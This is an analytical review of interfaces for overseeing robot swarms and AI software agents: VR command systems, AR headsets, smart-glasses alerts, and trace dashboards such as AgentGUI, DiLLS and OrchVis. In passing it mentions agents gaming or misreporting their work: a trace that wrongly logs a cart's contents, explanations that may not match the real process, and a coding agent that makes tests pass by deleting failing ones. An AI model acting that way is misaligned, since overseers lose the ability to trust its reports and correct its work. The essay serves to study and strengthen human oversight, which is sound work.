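This is good evidence that a trained person can direct a hundred robots through a real mission and, most of the time, not be overloaded. The result is impressive because the robots operated despite power lines, wind and unreliable radio contact, which rarely affect laboratory simulations much, but it is weaker evidence about oversight.

In a three-hour mission, 3.2% is about six minutes of overload. Even that short time could matter if it came mostly when several robots failed at once, because the commander would have struggled to respond when it was most important. Comparing the overload periods with the failure log would show whether this happened.

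I3 is mainly a visual display, so we would expect a headset to affect visual workload most. But the visual workload figure came from a model, not from measurements of the commanders' eyes, so it is also weak evidence of how hard the display was to watch.

Low workload also does not prove awareness, and a completed mission shows only that the swarm achieved enough of its goals, perhaps despite faults that nobody noticed. To measure oversight, the researchers would need to know how many robots went wrong, how many of those the commander noticed, and how quickly.

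The exercise had no flat-screen condition either, so it can't show how much VR contributed to the whole system's success. The CCAST team chose VR because a map seen from above can't properly show the sides of buildings, several floors or the space that a swarm fills. These are good reasons to use 3D graphics, but a monitor can show them too. The tactics, the dispatcher and the robots' own navigation handled much of the control, and they would have done the same for a commander at a desktop monitor.

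In *Application of Virtual Reality in Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023), people controlled an autonomous drone swarm with both a desktop and a VR interface. But the study's conclusions are based on the participants' own assessments, which are weak evidence of what they noticed.

A better comparison would be fairly easy to run, because I3 handles simulated robots exactly as it handles real ones. Trained commanders could run the same missions in the headset and with the same 3D model on a monitor, using the same tactics. The researchers could make a single drone stop inside a large group, or send a group over an area full of civilians, and record whether the commander noticed and stepped in. They could also vary the number of robots to see whether VR becomes more useful as the swarm grows, or whether grouping makes the choice of display unimportant.

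### A label for every robot

AugRE, from the University of Texas at Austin, takes almost the opposite approach to I3. The operator walks among the robots wearing a HoloLens 2, which labels each robot and each other headset wearer in the real scene. Regal, Suarez and colleagues (2024) report in *Augmented Reality User Interface for Command, Control, and Supervision* that the system can locate and communicate with more than 50 agents.

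To align the labels, the first robot on the scene stores a spatial anchor, which is a description of part of its surroundings. The others recognise the same place through their cameras and continually share their positions relative to it. A wearer can open a label to see a robot's battery level, distance and mode, watch its camera feed or take control of it. When someone starts driving a robot by hand, its label turns red for everyone.

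The labels also appear through buildings, so the wearer can find robots that are out of sight. But the headset only lets people select objects within about five metres, so if a robot is more than 4.5 metres away, the software draws its label at half size, 4.5 metres from the wearer in the robot's direction. A robot across the street and one 200 metres away then have labels of the same size, and the wearer has to open them to tell which is closer. An alignment error of one degree also makes a label point 3.5 metres to the side of a robot 200 metres away, which could be enough to put it over the wrong robot.

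The figure of 50 agents is how many the software can handle, not how many a person can supervise. In the demonstration, three people with headsets and two ground robots searched an area of about 200 by 400 metres for a blue barrel. One robot found it, and a supervisor at the base, about 200 metres away, drove that robot closer to inspect it. The system worked outdoors, but Regal and colleagues had not yet tested whether it improves users' awareness or teamwork.

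Fifty agents would probably have too many individual labels for the headset to show clearly. If the agents were spread evenly around the wearer, the HoloLens 2's 43-degree display would show only about six of the 50 labels at a time. If the agents were all in the same direction, their labels would overlap, and AugRE would then need to group them, as I3 does.

Unlike I3, AR lets the wearer look directly at nearby robots, so they might notice a broken wheel that no sensor has detected. Walker, Hamell and colleagues intend I3 to work alongside tablets and AR displays for people in the field. A commander could then direct groups while people on the ground checked the few robots near them. The people on the ground would also need a quick way to stop a whole group, because the robot they can see may be following the same faulty order as 20 others out of sight.

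## Software agents watched on smart glasses, virtual screens and dashboards

A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, works with text, files and commands, so it has no physical location for a headset to mark. Arrows on a floor help people because they show where a robot will travel, and a 3D scene helps with satellites because the distance between them matters. A designer can arrange a coding agent's work along a timeline, around a room or as buildings in a virtual city, but the positions mean only what the designer chooses.

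*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a flat-screen dashboard that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users start a task by choosing an empty desk, and any helpers the agent creates appear as small figures beside it. The office may make agents easier to find again, but the distance between two desks does not show whether the agents' work conflicts.

### What a display can draw on

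Displays of software agents rely mainly on the trace, which is the recorded history of a run. Depending on the software, it contains:

- messages between the user and the agent, or among several agents
- tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other software to search the web, edit a file or run a test, and the results that come back
- the agent's stated reasoning, in which it describes what it is doing and why
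- permission requests, such as a request to make a payment or delete a folder

A display can show only what a program has recorded, and people easily miss a choice that the agent never pointed out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at a Seattle aquarium. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed. Magentic-UI prompted one, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

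The trace can also be wrong. Another participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. As with a robot that leaves its displayed path, the operator needs evidence of what happened as well as the agent's account. For a browser agent, that evidence could be the web page. For a coding agent, it could be the changed files, or test results from a program that the agent can't edit.

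For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build systems of several cooperating agents. One often had to work out whether the agents had carried out the planned actions, because the logs didn't record it. Developers can program the software to request more explanation from the agents, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that an AI model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Displaying the explanation more prominently in a headset wouldn't make it more accurate.

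### Coding agents on smart glasses

In 2026, the smart-glasses maker Even Realities introduced Terminal Mode, which displays the status of coding agents on its G2 glasses. The glasses have a simple AR display which, according to Dezeen's *Even G2 smart glasses by Even Realities*, shows neon-green text like that of an old computer terminal. The status isn't anchored to anything in the room, so it looks the same in a café as at a desk.

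The agents run on the wearer's laptop, where a small program sends their status to a phone app, which passes it to the glasses over Bluetooth. Engadget's *Even Realities' G2 smart glasses will keep an eye on your AI* describes a persistent icon that shows whether an agent is thinking, listening or executing, and an alert when it needs attention. The wearer can then use a controller ring to choose a prepared reply or record a spoken instruction. When several agents are running, a double tap lists all the sessions and a single tap opens one, according to the company's replies on Product Hunt.

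In Product Hunt's *Terminal Mode by Even Realities*, the company describes its approach as showing "state, not logs". The glasses alert the wearer only when an agent is blocked, waiting for an answer or ready for review. In the company's own tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the alert appeared 0.5 to 1 second after the agent began to wait.

Several commenters at the launch said they often noticed a stalled agent 15 or 20 minutes late. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes between questions. If the wearer takes 20 minutes to answer each one, the agent works for 30 of every 50 minutes, or 60% of the time. If the wearer answers within a minute, it works about 97% of the time. This large gain in output doesn't depend on how well the wearer judges the agent's work.

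A status line can show the wearer which agent is waiting, which supports perception, the first level of awareness. To decide whether a request is acceptable, the wearer also has to understand what the command would do and predict its consequences. For example, an agent might ask to delete a folder of old test results. This is harmless if the folder contains only copies, but the wearer can't tell whether it does from the word "delete" and half a file path.

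One commenter asked how the glasses would stop someone from approving a destructive command after seeing one line of it. Even Realities answered that the line only signals that the agent needs attention, and that wearers can open the session and scroll through the full context before they approve anything sensitive. This is sensible, but it relies on the wearer to recognise which requests are sensitive, and the company also advertises approving "simple actions with a tap". If one request in 50 is harmful, a wearer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time but will prevent no harm.

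Agents that never ask for help, like robots with faults they can't detect, are a bigger problem for oversight. Stuff's *Even Realities G2 smart glasses feature Terminal Mode* (2026) suggests that a wearer might be able to halt an unauthorised operation with the ring, but the wearer would first have to know about it. If an agent deletes the wrong database without asking, or misunderstands its task, the display may show only that it is running.

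A better alert system could also use a separate program to detect risky actions, such as deleting many files or contacting an unfamiliar server, and alert the wearer even if the agent had not asked for permission. The program would need a way to pause the agent until the wearer answered, because a command can finish long before someone out for a walk reads the alert.

Even Realities promotes Terminal Mode for coffee runs, walks and workouts, when the wearer has other things to watch. A status icon probably takes less attention than the map and floor arrows in the Duke trial, but reading a session while crossing a road could take more. The company's product page includes quotes from enthusiastic users but no measurements of how many bad requests users catch.

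### An AI assistant beside the monitor

The closest controlled experiment with AR is *Crossing Realities Has a Cost* (Gemici, Bashar and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 people wrote documents in LaTeX, a typesetting system that compiles typed commands into a finished page. They needed an AI assistant's help to expand and shorten text, arrange figures and build a table. Each person used the assistant on the same monitor as the document, on a second monitor, and in an AR panel next to the monitor, seen through a Meta Quest 3.

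In a first trial with 18 other people, an earlier version of the panel was slower than either one or two monitors. Turning the head towards the panel redirected the keyboard, so people sometimes typed in the wrong place, and they had to press a virtual button by hand to transfer text. The researchers then let people use the mouse and keyboard for everything. Moving the cursor into an orange bar between the document and the panel switched the keyboard from one to the other, and selecting text in the panel copied it automatically.

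Even with these improvements, people took on average 33.5% to 43.8% longer with the panel than with two monitors, depending on the task. The statistical test compared the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people, and found a difference of 0.266 (p < 0.01). If these were natural logarithms, as the averages suggest, a typical time was about 30% longer with the panel (95% confidence interval about 14% to 49%). The researchers report no significant difference in time between the panel and a single monitor.

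They also measured how long people took to do something useful, such as type or scroll, after switching between the document and the assistant. The logarithms again give the relative times:

| Measure | One monitor | Two monitors | AR panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resume after a switch, relative to two monitors | About 3.1 times | 1 | About 3.6 times |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 72.0 | 87.9 | 75.6 |
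| People who ranked it first | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| People who ranked it last | 13 | 1 | 4 |

Gemici and colleagues attribute much of the panel's switching delay to the boundary between the real and virtual displays. But people with one monitor never crossed that boundary, and they took about three times as long to resume as people with two. The results are therefore clearer evidence that two monitors make switching easy than that AR makes it hard. Some of the panel's delay may also come from steering the cursor through the orange bar.

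The headset's cameras may have slowed people down too. In the AR condition, people saw the real monitor through the Quest 3's video, and Wang, Ping and colleagues found in eye-chart tests that this headset makes real text less sharp. Gemici and colleagues used large fonts and encountered no readability problems, but slightly slower reading would be hard to notice. Optical glasses would leave the monitor's text sharper.

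Preferences again differed from performance. Almost as many participants ranked the AR panel first as ranked two monitors first, and the overall difference in ranking was not significant. They rated the panel especially highly for novelty and stimulation. Part of that appeal might fade, since eight of the 18 participants had used AR fewer than four times before.

This was a writing task, so we can learn little from it about monitoring. The participants moved text back and forth constantly, while someone watching a coding agent might switch to it only a few times an hour, so a few seconds per switch would hardly matter. The researchers also counted time without typing, scrolling or clicking as idle, although an operator spends much of the job reading without doing any of these. By that measure, people with the AR panel were idle for more of their time in the assistant than people with two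 monitors.

Gemici and colleagues suggest using AR for information people only glance at, such as an agent's plan, progress or test results, and keeping prompting, editing and the decision to accept or reject changes on the desktop. This is a hypothesis, as they did not test such a display. Terminal Mode already shows this kind of information on glasses, but it also lets people approve actions there.

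As of December 2026, there seems to be no published trial in which people used AR or VR to oversee software agents, though one could exist outside the research preprints. Related work with smart glasses has other aims. *VisionClaw* (2026), for example, is about agents that carry out everyday tasks for the wearer. The available evidence on whether people catch software agents' mistakes comes from people using flat screens.

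### Catching mistakes on a flat screen

People miss many of an agent's errors, even with a full monitor and time to look. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed tasks wrong. The aquarium question was the worst, with 10 of 12 answers wrong. In six of those runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer.

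The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist showed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. The checklist also took the longest to use.

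A flowchart is already a spatial display, and it made the agent's overall plan easy to follow but hid mistakes within the steps. For example, an agent can search the right website in the right order and still copy the wrong number. Turning an agent's work into a 3D scene could hide mistakes in the same way.

For the final study, the team linked the checklist to the full trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

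| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before and felt more confident about the ones they missed. The time saving is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

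The green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the interface showed a check mark. A check mark would be better evidence if the requirement were verified without using the agent's account.

These people missed 46% of the wrong answers, even with a monitor, a web browser and about four minutes per answer. Someone approving work from a few lines of green text during a workout would probably do worse, though permission requests can be simpler to judge than finished answers.

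Zhao and colleagues report better results for a narrower skill, finding information in a trace. Their AgentGUI dashboard has separate views for the agent's actions, the time it spent on each activity, its files and its commands. Eight people answered questions about two recorded runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard with the same categories of information. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the other dashboard (p = 0.023), and got 93% of answers right compared with 80% (p = 0.031).

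Only eight people were tested, but the speed gain was consistent on some questions. The researchers measured each person's speed difference between the two dashboards, then calculated how often an average difference at least as large would arise if each person's difference were equally likely to go either way. Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. The p-value for questions about how the agent had spent its time was this low, which is possible only if all eight people were faster with AgentGUI.

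The quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, so it didn't test whether they would know what to look for. Similarly, in the satellite experiment, people in VR could answer questions about the fuel level but often didn't notice it passing a mark when nobody asked. Likewise, an operator who can quickly find out which files an agent changed still needs a reason to check them.

AgentGUI can also use another AI model as a manager, which compares an agent's work with the task and tells the agent what is missing. In 50 runs for each of four small models, one audit by the manager raised the completion rate by 6 to 34 percentage points. The scoring checked only whether the required files were present, so it doesn't measure whether the manager recognises bad work. The researchers also didn't compare the audit with simply telling the agent to try again.

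DiLLS, a tool by Sheng and colleagues, helps developers find out why a group of agents failed. Its top layer lists the group's plans and where they got stuck. The next layer shows the steps within each action, and the last shows the original logs. To fill gaps in the logs, DiLLS prompts the agents to report whether they are making progress.

Twelve developers each spent up to 20 minutes diagnosing one failed run with DiLLS and another with chronological logs. They identified an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the logs (p < 0.05). The difference was largest for failures that are hard to see in a single log entry, such as an unsuitable plan or a skipped action. Developers were also more confident with DiLLS (4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4).

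There was no list of correct answers, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. Of the failures found with DiLLS, 58% were found by all three developers who examined the run, compared with 20% with the logs. This agreement could mean that the diagnoses were better, or that everyone looked in the same places because they had read the same AI-written summary. One developer did catch a mistake in the summary. The agents had reported progress after a new plan, but they had only found the same web address again and still lacked the information they needed. The developers also knew beforehand that the run had failed, whereas an operator watching live agents would have to discover a failure.

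In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) proposes showing users their goals first and the agents' steps only when something needs attention. In a travel example, the display flags a conflict between an outbound flight and an evening show, suggests fixes and pauses only the affected work. Zhou has not yet tested the design with users.

OrchVis checks results against hard constraints, which the plan must meet, and soft ones, which are preferences. It gives each goal a score:

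score = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints),

where λ sets the importance of preferences. Suppose λ is 0.5. A trip that meets four of five hard constraints and all four preferences scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A trip that meets every hard constraint but only one preference scores 1 + 0.125 = 1.125, so the trip that breaks a requirement gets the higher score. OrchVis also reports separately whether the goal has been achieved, and an operator should look at that before the score.

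Hiding an agent's steps once it has achieved its goal saves the operator's attention, but how the agent achieved the goal can matter as much as the result. For example, a coding agent could make every test pass by deleting the ones that failed. An operator who sees only the completed goal would approve the work, so a goal display needs to be paired with constraints on what the agent may do to reach the goal.

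### Graphs of connected agents

Groups of agents have a structure that 3D graphics might clarify. A designer can draw each agent as a dot and each exchange of messages as a line between two dots. A common layout method treats the lines as springs that pull connected dots together, while all the dots push each other apart. Distance is then meaningful, because agents that work closely together tend to end up near each other.

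*Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (Joos, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 138 papers on network graphs in VR, AR and other immersive displays, 59 of them with user studies. The strongest case for 3D is for following a path through a tangle of lines. Lines that cross on a flat picture separate when each eye gets a slightly different view, or when the picture shifts as the viewer's head moves. In an experiment by Ware and Mitchell, people traced paths with 90% accuracy in a 3D graph of 1,000 nodes, but in 2D they reached that accuracy only with 33 nodes.

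The movement helped more than showing each eye a separate image. Most of that evidence comes from special 3D monitors, not headsets. An ordinary monitor can also rotate a 3D graph, so it might provide a good part of the benefit, though some studies have found that stereo images help further.

The advantage of 3D displays depends on the size of the graph and the question. Greffard and colleagues found that stereo 3D helped people identify clusters in complex graphs, while 2D was faster for simple ones. Kotlarek and colleagues found that VR helped people interpret a network's structure, while a 2D desktop display helped them remember positions better. Remembering positions matters when an operator needs to return quickly to an agent that caused trouble earlier.

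Results for AR are more mixed. In one study, AR on a mobile device helped novices, but not experienced developers, identify dependencies between parts of a large program. The study closest to overseeing software agents may be one by Ask and colleagues, in which people worked together on cybersecurity. A stereoscopic AR display improved their situation awareness and reduced their need to communicate, but they recognised the network's structure better in 2D. Many of the studies in the review changed both the display and the number of dimensions, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

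Most of the graphs were small, with a median of 120 nodes among the 46 study papers that gave a number. Joos and colleagues found only one study that focused on how performance changes as graphs grow. A graph of 1,200 agents would have ten times the median number of nodes, and it would leave out any unlogged channel if it used only the official message logs.

Unlike a fixed graph, a graph of live agents can change its layout with each new exchange of messages, so an agent that was on the left a minute ago may now be at the back. Keeping the nodes in place would help people remember where they are, but the distance between them would gradually stop reflecting which agents work together. A designer could instead update the layout only when the operator asks.

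The most promising use is probably tracing how a mistake spread. If one agent misreads a file and passes the wrong figure to others, the operator has to follow the connections to find every agent that used it. 3D graphs have helped with this kind of path tracing, though nobody seems to have tested it with software agents.

After reaching the right agent, the operator still has to read its messages and files. A VR headset would have to display that text itself, usually less sharply than a monitor does. Optical AR glasses could show the graph beside a real monitor and leave the text on the monitor, but the operator would then have to switch between the two, as people did with the AI assistant.
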